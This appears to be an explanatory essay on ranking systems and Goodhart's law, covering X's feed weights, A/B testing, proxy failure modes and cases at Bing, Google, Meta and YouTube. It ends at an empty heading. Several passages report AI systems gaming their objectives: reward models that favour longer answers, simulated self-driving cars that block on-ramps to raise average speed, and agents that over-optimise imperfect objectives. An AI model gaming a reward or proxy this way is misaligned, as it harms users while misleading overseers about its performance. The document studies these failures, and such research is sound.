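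Mick reports that the weight on "not interested" went from −43.2 in August to −55.72 in December, so the action lowered a post's score more than before. But the weight on likes rose by 42% over the same period, so the penalty fell from 86 times the weight of a like to 79 times. Copying the link fell from 40 times the weight of a like to 28 times. If the model's predictions kept the same scale, likes gained influence compared with most of the other actions for which both figures are available. This is surprising because Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* reported that Musk announced changes in October that would make the feed rely less on likes, reposts and replies. The weights don't reflect that change, though X may have reduced its reliance on these actions in other parts of the system.

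X also adjusts the scores after adding up the terms. According to JOPR, it multiplies the score by 0.75 if the viewer doesn't follow the author, and applies the same discount to replies and reposts from accounts the viewer does follow. To stop one author from filling the feed, it also reduces the score of each further post by the same person. In the August code, a post with k higher-ranked posts by the same author keeps this share of its score:

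0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ

The second post therefore keeps 62.5% and the third about 44%. Other steps give some new posts by little-known authors a chance and spread out posts that are too similar. These adjustments are decisions by X's staff about what a feed should look like, not predictions of engagement, and they limit how far the engagement formula determines the feed.

### Who sets the weights

xAI wrote in the notes to its January release, xAI's *X algorithm*, that it had removed "every single hand-engineered feature" from the system. Features are the inputs that engineers used to design for the model, and Phoenix now learns from people's histories instead. People still choose the weights, because no log of behaviour can show how many likes a reply is worth to the company.

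Product managers often make these choices for simple reasons. In July 2026, X's head of product, Nikita Bier, announced a "small tweak" to make friends' posts and replies more visible to each other. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* quotes him as saying that the reply section had felt like "a battleground with people you don't recognize". The August code seems to contain the part of this change that affects the main feed. If two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight of 5 on a predicted reply to an original post. In the example, if only post A came from such a friend, its score would rise from 0.075 to 0.15, and it would move ahead of B.

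A company can then tune the weights with A/B tests. The team shows one group of users the current ranking and another a ranking with, say, a higher weight on comments, then compares the groups on a proxy metric and some guardrails. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, an independent guide to the 2023 code, notes that X can test different weights and vary them by user or region, so the published values may not apply to everyone. YouTube can also test changes to the reward that its model learns to maximise.

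### When the proxy is both target and judge

These tests are less informative than they seem if the proxy metric contains the same actions as the ranking formula. Suppose a team is considering raising the weight on comments from 3 to 5. Post A ranks first with the old weight, and post B ranks first with the new one. Out of 1,000 people who see only the top post, A gets 100 likes and 5 comments, while B gets 40 likes and 20 comments.

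If the team's proxy metric is likes plus five times comments, the new formula wins 140 points to 125. If the metric is likes plus three times comments, the old formula wins 115 to 100. Users behave the same way in both cases, so the result depends only on the weight the team had already chosen for comments.

If the predictions are accurate and each choice affects only the immediate response, ranking items by their predicted responses, weighted as in the metric, maximises that metric. A team that keeps testing ranking weights against the metric will therefore tend to arrive at the metric's weights, but the team can't learn from these tests whether those weights are sensible.

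An A/B test on the same proxy measures what people do, so it can still reveal that the model's predictions were wrong or that people closed the app sooner. But it has the same errors as the formula about what an action means. For example, when someone comments to complain that a post is misleading, the comment becomes a positive label in training, raises the scores of similar posts, and then counts in favour of the new formula in the test.

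Judging the formula by retention would avoid this circularity, but as with other product changes, the test may need millions of users in each group to detect a realistic effect. A team can instead set the weights in its proxy metric using past experiments that showed whether changes that raised comments also raised retention. The ranking formula is then based on evidence about the north star metric, at least for changes similar to those already tested.

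### Training signals that predict return visits

Companies can also train the model to predict more than likes and comments. They look for behaviour that appears soon after a recommendation and helps predict whether the person will return.

A music service might start with listeners who currently visit equally often, so that it isn't simply comparing fans with casual users. It would then check which behaviours this month predict more frequent visits several months later. Candidates could include saving a song, returning to an artist found through a recommendation, or trying a new genre. If saving songs predicts more visits, engineers can add a reward for saves and test the new model.

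The first step still compares people rather than product changes, so the final A/B test has to measure return visits as well as saved songs. Otherwise, saved songs would be both what the ranking optimises and how its success is measured, as comments were in the earlier example.

While building their proxy metric at Google, Zito and colleagues found several auxiliary metrics that correlated with the north star metric but were "not holistic enough" for the final proxy. They added these signals directly to Google's machine-learning systems, which led to several launches that they say improved the long-term user experience. They call this the most important benefit of developing proxies.

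A narrow signal may be more useful in a ranking model than in a launch review. Satisfying watches from the home page are little help in judging a change to search, but a model that ranks the home page doesn't need information about search. Because Google left these signals out of the final proxy, it also wasn't judging the models by exactly the quantities they were optimised for. Zito and colleagues give no figures for the launches, so it is unclear how much the signals helped.

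Adding a metric to the model also changes the conditions under which the team found it. In past experiments, the metric moved mostly as a side effect of changes made for other purposes. Once the model is rewarded for raising the metric, optimisation favours any available way of doing so.

### How hard the system searches

A team that tests ideas one at a time can exploit a weak proxy only if someone thinks of a way to do it. The team then has to build the change, wait for the test results and get it through a launch review, where a colleague may object that, for example, a pulsing like button won't help anyone find better music.

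A ranking system can promote posts that no engineer would propose promoting. Suppose posts with an obvious factual mistake attract many comments from people correcting it. The model learns from the logs that such posts get comments, and the formula moves them up. Nobody reviews that individual choice, and the people reviewing the launch see only that comments have risen.

Ranking also involves far more choices than experimentation does. A very large platform may run 100,000 experiments a year, but if ten million people each load a feed five times a day, the ranking system produces 50 million lists a day. JOPR describes how X gathers a few thousand candidate posts for a typical new request, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35.

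Choosing from thousands of candidates also favours items with more extreme scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the better of two items is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, while the best of 2,000 is about 3.4 above it. The top of a feed therefore consists of items with unusually high predicted engagement, which may not be the items on which the link between engagement and retention was established. An A/B test usually compares averages over ordinary and extreme items together, so a proxy that works well in the test may work less well at the top of the ranking.

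People who post on the platform also learn what gets attention and make more of it. In August, Foreground Digital advised writing posts that people forward, because "You can beg for a like" but not for a copied link. By December, Mick had found checks in X's code for posts that push people to reply, share or click. According to X's description of one label, predicted replies don't count towards the ranking of a post that carries it, but Mick could not confirm that X had switched this rule on. The code also named a check for "copy link bait", meaning posts that ask readers to copy the link.

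## Why a proxy and its goal separate under optimisation

An author can raise a post's score by begging readers to copy its link, without making the post better. Manheim and Garrabrant call this an adversarial failure, because someone with other aims exploits the metric. They distinguish it from regressional failure, where a high score is partly luck, extremal failure, where optimisation goes beyond the range in which the proxy worked, and causal failure, where a company raises the proxy without advancing the goal. These failures often occur together but have different remedies.

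### Regressional failure

Suppose a music service has 100 candidates for the top song on a playlist and picks the one with the most predicted likes. Suppose also that predicted likes (the proxy) and a song's true value to the listener both follow bell curves, with a correlation of 0.6. On average, the chosen song's predicted likes are about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, but its true value is only 0.6 × 2.5, or 1.5, standard deviations above the mean.

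The top-scoring song falls short of its score because a song can score highly by being good, by having an error in its favour, or both. This resembles the winner's curse, except that the error may come from a lasting feature of the song, such as a catchy title, so more data about likes won't remove it.

Regressional failure reduces the gain but doesn't reverse it. With 10,000 songs to choose from, the winner's expected true value would rise to 2.3. Even with 100 songs, there is only about a 4% chance that the winner is worse than the average song.

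*Embedded Agency* (2019), an article on the theory of AI agents, describes this as the easiest kind of failure to overcome, because Bayesian statistics can correct for it. To make the correction, the service multiplies each score by its correlation with true value. This changes the choice only if some scores are more reliable than others. A song with a score of 2.5 and a correlation of 0.6 has an expected value of 1.5, so it should rank below one with a score of 2.0 and a correlation of 0.9, whose expected value is 1.8.

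*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that Goodhart's original law wasn't about this effect. That seems right, since Goodhart described regularities that collapse, and here the correlation across all songs is still 0.6 after the service chooses.

### Extremal failure

Suppose a video service uses extra viewing as its proxy. A change that adds x hours of viewing a week has a value to the viewer of 4x − x², because the first hours fill dull evenings and later ones cut into sleep. Every change the service has tested added between 0 and 1 hour.

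| Extra hours (x) | True value | Forecast from past tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 0 | 12.2 |
| 5 | −5 | 15.2 |

The forecast comes from the straight line that best fits the tested range. If the past tests were spread evenly over this range, the correlation between extra hours and value was 0.996, which would reassure almost any team. But value peaks at two extra hours and falls back to zero at four.

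Manheim and Garrabrant call this model insufficiency, because the formula is too simple even though it fits the available data well. Very precise data might have shown that the line bends. In the other form of extremal failure, a change in regime, the relationship itself changes at some boundary, and data from below the boundary cannot show this. Schultzberg suggests that this might happen with likes, which would improve retention until a listener has liked hundreds of songs and then make no difference.

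A team can avoid the worst of this by increasing hours in small steps and measuring value at each one. At 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 hours, it would find values of 3, 3.75, 4 and 3.75, and could stop when value fell. A team that measured only hours would see them rise steadily and miss the fall in value.

### Causal failure

A company can break the link between a proxy and its goal by acting on the proxy directly. In Schultzberg's example of Spotify's like button, a team believes that more likes mean more retention, so it enlarges the button, moves it to a more prominent place or adds an animation. Likes rise by 20%, but retention barely moves. Schultzberg bases the example on real experiments but publishes no data from them.

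In the earlier streaming example, a better recommendation model raised the share of listeners who like a song by 0.5 percentage points and retention by 0.05, and better music caused both increases. The new button raises likes by 20%, from 30% to 36%, without improving the music. Because this 6-point increase is twelve times as large as the earlier one, the team might expect retention to rise by 0.6 percentage points, but most or all of that gain never appears.

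Randomisation doesn't prevent this mistake. The A/B test shows that the button causes more likes, but not that more likes cause people to stay. Manheim and Garrabrant call such an intervention metric manipulation and compare it to changing pupils' grades, which doesn't improve their learning.

The button also makes likes less useful. One in six listeners who now like a song does so because of the button, and a recommender that learns from likes will treat their likes the same as the rest.

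A similar problem can arise in training language models, where a reward model scores the answers. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. Informative answers tend to be both longer and better, so the reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores. Selecting for a high score then produces longer answers that are no better.

Promoting the like button would improve retention if likes themselves kept people subscribed, perhaps because a library of saved songs gives them a reason to return. Schultzberg accepts this in principle but thinks it is extremely difficult to verify. The extra likes could even reduce retention, as in the surrogate paradox, if listeners come back to a library full of songs they don't love.

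### Adversarial failure

A platform that rewards engagement with reach or money gives creators their own reason to raise its metrics. Manheim and Garrabrant compare such cases to a story from colonial India, in which the British authorities paid for dead cobras and people began breeding cobras to collect the reward.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, study this with a model in which creators compete to be recommended. Each creator divides effort between quality and tricks such as clickbait. Viewers like quality and dislike tricks. Both increase engagement, but tricks do so with less effort. Viewers refuse anything that would leave them worse off than not watching.

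Suppose a creator has ten hours to make a video. Each hour spent on quality adds 1 to engagement and 1 to the viewer's benefit. Each hour spent on tricks adds 3 to engagement and subtracts 1 from the benefit. The viewer leaves if the total benefit falls below zero. Ten hours of quality produce an engagement of 10 and a benefit of 10. But the creator gets the most engagement by spending five hours on each, which doubles engagement to 20 and reduces the viewer's benefit to zero.

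A creator with twenty hours would spend ten on quality and ten on tricks, so the higher-quality video would also contain more tricks. Immorlica and colleagues prove that quality and tricks are positively correlated in their model, and they find the same pattern in Twitter data. A platform therefore can't find the tricks just by looking for poor content.

They also show that average quality can fall when tricks take more time. In the example, if tricks took no time, the creator could spend all ten hours on quality and then add as many tricks as the viewer would tolerate. The viewer's benefit would still be zero, so higher quality doesn't necessarily make viewers better off.

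Ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations once creators have adapted to it. It can even produce less engagement than ranking by quality, although that comparison is idealised because platforms often can't observe quality. In the model, viewers can also judge a video before watching it. Clickbait works largely because real viewers can't, so the model may understate the harm.

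Creators also adjust how much they publish. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (2024) models this choice and finds that a platform can trade users' short-term satisfaction against creators' long-term activity by changing how much its algorithm explores.

An ordinary A/B test misses nearly all of this. If 1% of users get a new ranking, creators have little reason to change what they make, and anything they do change reaches both groups. A holdback has the same weakness after launch, because its users keep the old ranking but see the content that creators now make for the new one.

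### Objectives that leave something out

Optimising a proxy can also do harm simply because the proxy omits part of what matters, even without luck, trickery or a misunderstood relationship. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* for a world with several attributes that people want more of. Limited resources force trade-offs, and the proxy counts only some of these attributes.

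In their recommender example, the attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The proxy is based on revenue and engagement quality, the easier ones to measure. Suppose the feed starts with little of these two and plenty of the others:

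| Stage | Revenue | Engagement quality | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Highest value | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Near the end | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest proxy | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation increases the value at first, then undoes those gains. The last step raises the proxy by only 1% but lowers the value by nearly 2 points.

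If the optimisation settles at a final state, every attribute omitted from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If an omitted attribute such as diversity were still above its minimum, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed attention to increase revenue. That would raise the proxy, so the state would not be final.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show when total value must fall below any given level u. Among all possible states worth at least u, one has the highest proxy. From that state, the system can reach an even higher proxy by lowering an omitted attribute further. The new state must be worth less than u, because its proxy is higher than that of any state worth at least u.

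The argument assumes that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad, and that at least one omitted attribute can get very bad. In the example nothing goes below zero, so the loss stops at 14.14. The theorem concerns optimisation carried to its limit, so a company can't use it to predict when the decline will begin. A better recommendation model may also improve all four attributes at once if the feed isn't yet using people's attention well.

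One remedy is to keep changing the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. In the example, this is 1/(2s) for an attribute at level s. At the start it is 0.5 for revenue and 0.07 for well-being, so the company is right to promote revenue. When all four attributes reach 5, every sensitivity is 0.1, and the company should stop. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimising the most sensitive attributes raises total value as long as the steps are small and the system wastes no resources. But the company would have to know how sensitive value is to well-being, which they call extremely challenging to measure.

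### Heavy-tailed errors

Even a proxy with a purely random error can become useless if very large errors are common enough. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) model the proxy as the goal plus an error and study how the goal changes as selection on the proxy becomes stricter. The result depends on the tail of the error, meaning how quickly large errors become rare.

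Suppose half of all posts are good, with a value of 1, and half are bad, with a value of 0. Each post's proxy score is its value plus an error, and the feed shows posts that score above a threshold. At a threshold of 10, a good post needs an error above 9 to appear, and a bad post needs an error above 10. The share of good posts in the feed therefore depends on how much rarer errors above 10 are than errors above 9.

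| Threshold | Good posts, bell-curve error | Good posts, exponential error | Good posts, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 94% | 73% | 77% |
| 6 | 99.7% | 73% | 63% |
| 10 | over 99.9% | 73% | 58% |
| 100 | almost 100% | 73% | 51% |

The bell curve has a standard deviation of 1, the exponential distribution has a mean of 1, and under the power law the chance of an error above x is 1/x³. Under the power law, an error above 100 is only 3% rarer than one above 99, so a very high score is almost no evidence of a post's quality. Stricter selection then makes the feed worse until it is no better than a random choice. If the errors are unrelated to quality, the feed doesn't become worse than random.

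Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove general versions of both outcomes for errors that are independent of the goal. If the error has a heavy tail and the goal a sufficiently lighter one, the goal's expected value returns to its average as the proxy threshold rises, because extremely high proxy scores almost always come from large errors and the goal keeps its usual distribution. If the error's tail is lighter than exponential and the goal has no upper limit, the goal's expected value grows without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang add that when both tails follow power laws, a proxy works very well among the highest scores if the goal has the heavier tail, as it might on a platform where a few posts are exceptional.

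El-Mhamdi and Hoang also offer a rule of thumb that a company should select at least a share √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. With a correlation of 0.9, this means keeping at least about 48% of candidates, and selecting only the top 1% would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The rule comes from cases with a bounded goal and power-law errors, and is far too strict for bell-curve errors. Applied generally, it would rule out almost any ranking.

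They also simulate a recommender whose user's tastes drift towards whatever it shows. The user starts with a preference of 0.2 on a numerical scale. In each of 100 rounds, the recommender suggests a number, the user asks for a higher or lower one, and the recommender adjusts. The designers choose the size of the adjustments but assume that tastes drift much less than they do.

Across 100,000 simulated settings, the designers' estimate of satisfaction correlated at 0.8 with actual satisfaction. Yet the setting with the best estimate scored 986 in actual satisfaction, while the best possible setting scored 56,539. This contrast arises partly from the scoring formula, which gives up to 100,000 points for a perfect match in a single round but only about 100 for a miss of 0.1, so a few lucky matches can determine which setting scores highest. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider the simulation compelling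 evidence about practice.

Engineers often try to limit the damage from errors by penalising a new model for behaving differently from the old one. They usually measure the difference with the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities the two models give to each output. Kwa and colleagues prove that heavy tails can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose a new model raises the average proxy score by about 1 because one in a thousand of its recommendations now scores at least 1,000. If the old model's scores follow the power law from the table, the KL divergence is about 0.01 units, because the old model already produced such scores occasionally. If they follow the exponential distribution, it is about 1 unit, nearly eighty times as much.

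### Errors that depend on quality

The reassuring results for light tails assume that the error is unrelated to the goal. Kwa and colleagues show how easily this can fail. Suppose post quality follows a standard bell curve, and the proxy measures quality perfectly for posts more than one standard deviation from the average. For the mediocre posts in between, it adds a bell-curve error with a standard deviation of 2.

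The error averages zero at every level of quality and has a light tail. But a post can score above 4 only if its quality is extraordinary or if it is mediocre and has a large error, and more than 99% of the posts above 4 are mediocre. Kwa and colleagues examined reward models that seemed to have light tails. They think dependence of this general kind explains why language models can still get worse when engineers optimise them hard against a reward model.

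Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, study two cases of dependence. When goal and error jointly follow bell curves, with variances a and b and covariance c, the average goal above a high threshold m is approximately

m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

This rises with m whenever a + c is positive, which is also when the proxy and goal are positively correlated. So a proxy that works on average keeps working, however hard the company optimises it. The formulas for proxy quality and blended metrics in earlier sections rely on the same bell-curve assumption, so a company can't use them to predict extremal failure.

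In their other case, large errors occur mainly when the goal is low. If the error follows a power law where the chance of an error above x is 1/x², the average goal among selected items falls from 1 to about 1/10,000 as the threshold rises to 100. With a lighter tail of 1/x³, it falls to about 1/1,000,000. Because the lighter tail produces the larger drop here, a company can't judge the danger from the error's tail alone.

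### Staying close to what the company has tested

Skalse and colleagues proved in 2022 that it is usually impossible to find a proxy that is safe however hard a system optimises it. They call a proxy unhackable if no change in behaviour raises it while lowering the true goal. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their results. If a system can vary its behaviour continuously in every direction, the only useful unhackable proxy is one that ranks all behaviours exactly as the goal does. If the system has a finite set of options, a safe proxy that differs from the goal always exists, except in some special cases. For example, if a company has only three ranking formulas to choose from, likes are a safe proxy as long as they put the three in the same order as retention does.

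*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) sets a weaker requirement, that a proxy correlate with the goal under the system's current behaviour. It counts optimisation as a failure if the goal ends up worse than before. In one of the paper's simulations, some self-driving cars share a road with human drivers, and average speed is the proxy for short journey times. When optimised for speed, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which kept the motorway fast but left everyone on the ramps stuck. The true score fell from −2.28 to −57.38. Adding a penalty for departures from ordinary driving raised it to −1.15.

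Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a guarantee that is easy to apply to a recommender:

true gain ≥ r × p − √(1 − r²) × √(D − p²)

Here, r is the correlation between proxy and goal under the current ranking, and p is the gain in the proxy. Gains are in standard deviations. D is the average squared proportional change in how often the platform shows each item, weighted by how often it showed the item before. If every item's exposure rises or falls by half, D is 0.25.

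Suppose r is 0.6 and a new ranking raises the proxy by 0.5. The smallest change that can achieve this has D = 0.25 and guarantees a true gain of at least 0.30. If the platform gets the same proxy gain with D = 0.35, the guaranteed minimum falls to about 0.05. With D = 0.5 it is −0.10, so the change might do harm. The true gain therefore depends on how the platform achieves the proxy gain as well as on its size, and promoting many items slightly is safer than promoting a few heavily.

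The guarantee no longer holds if the new ranking shows anything the old one never showed. Liu and colleagues trained systems to do well in the worst case the formula allows, and these did better in the worst case than systems trained with Laidlaw and colleagues' method. None of the test environments was a recommender system.

Combining several proxies may also help. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a theoretical explanation for why combining reward models reduces the problem. But in the language-model experiment by Liu and colleagues, combining them improved the true score only slightly.

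Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue for limits in the more extreme setting of highly capable AI agents. They prove that under certain conditions, an agent that fully optimises a fixed, imperfect objective causes a catastrophe, while random behaviour is safe. An agent with the right intermediate level of capability does better than either.

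### When optimising a proxy is safe

Optimising a proxy is safe if its errors have light tails and are unrelated to the goal. A company can check part of this by counting how many posts get high scores. Suppose 1,000 posts in a million score above 10, about 125 score above 20, and 16 score above 40. Each doubling of the score divides the count by about eight, as in a heavy-tailed power law. If the tail were exponential, only about one post would score above 20. Kwa and colleagues ran similar checks on reward models, and they treat a light-tailed proxy as strong evidence of light-tailed errors.

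Capping extreme scores removes the heavy tail, but Kwa and colleagues warn that it can cause new errors if the extremes matter, as they would for a share-trading program. A company can't tell from engagement data whether errors are unrelated to the goal. To find out, it needs another measure of value for its highest-scoring posts, such as survey answers.

A proxy is also safe if it carries the whole effect of a change, so that raising it by any means raises the goal by the expected amount. No company can verify this for changes it hasn't yet thought of, but it can often disprove it with a small test of a change it has made. Under this condition, the like button should have raised retention by 0.6 percentage points. A test needs only about 16,000 users in each group to detect a gain that large, compared with 2.3 million for a gain of 0.05 points. A larger rise in the proxy therefore makes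 the expected gain in retention easier to check, although the team still has to wait 90 days.

The remaining option is to limit optimisation by staying near the conditions in which the company has seen the proxy work. A platform can calculate from its logs how far a new ranking shifts exposure, but much of a social feed is new every day, so it must first group posts by topic or creator to compare old and new exposure. Estimating r is harder, because retention is measured per person rather than per post. Even if the platform never changes its ranking again, creators will keep adapting to it, and the correlation it measured last year may no longer hold.

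These checks test a proxy only against the chosen goal. If that goal is retention, a proxy can pass all of them and still leave out something like community well-being.

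## Documented cases in which the metric and the goal moved apart

### Bing: worse results and more searches

A company's metric can improve because its product has got worse. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) describes an A/B test at Microsoft's search engine Bing in which a bug gave some users very poor search results. Among those users, queries per person rose by over 10% and revenue per person by over 30%. People who didn't find what they wanted searched again, and they clicked on more ads because the ads looked useful by comparison.

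Bing's executives had set query share (Bing's share of searches across all search engines) and revenue per search as their two main long-term goals. The bug raised both. If queries per user rise by 10% and revenue per user by 30%, revenue per search rises by about 18%.

To find a better metric, Kohavi and colleagues split the number of queries into three parts:

queries per month = users per month × sessions per user × queries per session

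A session starts with a query and ends after 30 minutes without activity. The number of users can't be used to judge an A/B test, because the company sets the size of each group. Queries per session are ambiguous, because they may rise when people are struggling and fall when people either find the answer quickly or give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore want queries per session to fall only if people still complete their task. That leaves sessions per user, which should rise because satisfied people come back more often.

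Here is an example with invented numbers:

| Version | Sessions per user | Queries per session | Queries per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 10.0 | 2.0 | 20.0 |
| With the bug | 9.8 | 2.3 | 22.5 |
| With better results | 10.2 | 1.8 | 18.4 |

A team that judged by queries per user would launch the version with the bug and reject the one with better results. Sessions per user ranks the three versions correctly.

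Bing made sessions per user a key part of the criterion for judging its experiments. Kohavi and colleagues advise raising revenue only if sessions per user don't fall. But the metric also rises when someone fails to find an answer and tries again an hour later. The researchers would have preferred to count completed tasks, but had no good way to identify them.

The test is strong evidence that queries and revenue can rise because a product got worse. Kohavi and colleagues inferred the long-term damage, which they didn't measure, by comparing the bug to a shop that raises its prices, earns more for a while and then loses customers to competitors.

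### Google: ads that people learn to ignore

Google had a similar conflict between immediate revenue and quality in its search advertising. Showing more ads brings in money straight away, but people who keep seeing poor ads may stop looking at them. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) calls this "ads blindness" and uses "ads sightedness" for the opposite effect, in which good ads make people more willing to click.

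An ordinary A/B test mixes the immediate effect of a different page with the effect of users learning to ignore ads. Researchers can separate the two by showing one group more ads than another for a few months and then showing both groups the same ads. If the group that used to see more ads now clicks on ads less often than the other group, its members have learned to ignore them.

Hohnhold and O'Brien developed experiments to measure such learning at Google, then built a model that predicts the long-term effect of a change from metrics available during a short test. They found that blindness and sightedness depended on the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked, measured by the ad's relevance and the quality of the page it led to. Google responded by giving quality more weight in the auction that selects ads. It also cut the number of ads on mobile search by 50%.

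Removing ads can reduce clicks in a short test without reducing them in the long run. Suppose a Google results page has four ads and people click each one 3% of the time, for a total of 0.12 clicks per search. Google removes the two worst ads, and the click rate on each remaining ad rises to 5%. Clicks fall to 0.10 per search, so a short test shows a 17% loss. If people then learn that the remaining ads are worth looking at and the rate reaches 6%, clicks return to 0.12 per search.

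Hohnhold and O'Brien conclude that showing fewer ads can have a neutral or even positive long-term effect on business. This is Google's own account, but the company had a financial reason to get the answer right before halving its ads.

### Meta: fewer notifications

Notifications can wear out people's attention in the same way. Each one may bring someone back today but also annoy them enough to turn notifications off. Meta's *Facebook Notifications AI system* lists the chance that a person will turn off push notifications among Facebook's predictions.

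Suppose a notification brings 0.02 extra visits on average, but has a one in 1,000 chance of making the person turn notifications off, which leads to 30 fewer visits over the next year. The expected loss is 0.03 visits, which is more than the gain. Only about one of those 30 visits would fall in the first two weeks, so a two-week test would show nearly all of the gain and almost none of the loss.

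Meta (2022) looked for Instagram users who didn't need notifications. Many very active users would see the stories in a daily digest anyway, but they are hard to tell apart from people who are active because of the notifications. For example, one person might open Instagram on 95% of days with a notification and 94% without, and another on 30% of days with one and 20% without. The first person may click on far more notifications, but sending them to the second produces ten times as many extra visits.

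Meta's *A new ranking framework for better notification quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a later system that lowers the score of notifications that are too similar to others in content, author or type. Meta reports that it sent significantly fewer notifications a day and that the click-through rate (the share of notifications people clicked) rose.

That result is less impressive than it sounds, because the click-through rate can rise while total clicks fall. If Instagram cut notifications from ten a day to five and the click-through rate rose from 5% to 8%, the rate would be 60% higher but total clicks would be 20% lower. To find out whether people were better off or used the app more, Meta would need to compare their visits and opinions over many months.

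### YouTube: from clicks to watch time

Until 2012, YouTube suggested videos in a way that rewarded clicks, so a misleading title or suggestive thumbnail could get a video suggested even if viewers left within seconds. In *Why We Focus on Watch Time*, a post for creators, YouTube announced that it would now favour videos that increased total viewing time, including time spent on videos watched afterwards. It later extended the change to search results.

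Suppose that out of 1,000 people who see each thumbnail, 100 click on video A and watch for one minute, while 50 click on video B and watch for six. A has twice as many clicks, but B has 300 minutes of viewing to A's 100. Changing the ranking metric from clicks to viewing time therefore moves B above A.

YouTube summed up the early results as "less clicking, more watching". Total watch time rose immediately and kept rising as engineers adjusted the system. Since watch time was the new target, its rise shows that the optimisation worked, but not that viewers were better off. The evidence on retention is more useful. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2021 account by Cristos Goodrow, an engineering executive at YouTube, who reported that clicks fell in the short term and retention increased in the long term.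 The paper gives no figures for either change.

Some creators were already trying to exploit YouTube's system by making their videos shorter, so that viewers would finish a larger share of them. Others made theirs longer to collect more minutes. YouTube warned both groups that this might not work, because it was measuring the length of the whole viewing session.

The main objection to watch time is that minutes watched aren't the same as satisfaction, since a viewer who stays up until two in the morning and regrets it counts as a success. YouTube's post says that if people watch more, "it signals to us that they're happier with the content they've found". The post also says that more viewing creates more opportunities for revenue, so the company had a reason to accept that interpretation.

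In early 2018, Adam Mosseri, who then ran Facebook's News Feed, made a similar criticism of his company, telling CNN that it was "slightly overvaluing" time spent. Facebook also cited research suggesting that watching videos passively was bad for people's well-being. YouTube no longer relies on watch time alone and now also predicts how viewers would answer surveys about a video.

### Losses that turned into gains, and gains into losses

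YouTube also lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Cunningham and colleagues report that watch time was down by 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and was higher than in a holdout group without the change. A team that ran a three-week test and launched only changes that raised watch time would have rejected this one.

In one test, Facebook removed many of the ranking terms that demote poor content for a random group of users. It called this group the minimal integrity holdout. Removing the penalties for clickbait and "adsfarm" pages had the largest effect. After one month these users were more active by most measures and were shown about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active overall.

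Cunningham and colleagues take the one-month result from an archive of leaked Facebook documents and the two-year result from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz. They give no figure for the later loss, but the groups were randomly assigned and the test was unusually long.

A likely reason for both reversals is that users learn from experience. An irritating video adds to watch time immediately, but people may not start visiting less often until they have opened many like it.

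### Facebook's points for meaningful interactions

In 2017, Facebook's users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before and writing fewer original posts. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal article, cites internal memos in which employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. In January 2018, the company announced that it would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends and family. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said publicly that he expected time spent and some measures of engagement to fall, but the time people did spend on Facebook to be more valuable.

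The company turned this idea into points. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth 5, and a "significant" comment, message or reshare was worth 30. According to *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, Metz's CNN article on the internal notes, a comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or similar units of text. Facebook then multiplied the points according to how the people were connected, for example by 0.5 for members of the same group and by 0.3 for strangers.

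Suppose a wedding photo gets 60 likes from friends, which count in full, for a total of 60 points. A political post gets ten long comments in which strangers insult each other. Even after the reduction for strangers, the comments earn 10 × 30 × 0.3, or 90 points.

Facebook's staff had a little over a month to choose the weights. They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also analysed experiments in which some posts received slightly more likes or comments, and estimated how many more original posts people would then write.

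This was a reasonable way to find out what encourages people to post but a poor way to find out what is good to read, because a comment may persuade its recipient to post again without improving the discussion for everyone else. Jenna Burrell of the nonprofit Data & Society pointed out to Metz that the note didn't mention asking people about the content of posts or comments. The surveys also showed that many people cared little about having their posts reshared, yet a reshare with enough text earned 30 points.

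### What happened after the change

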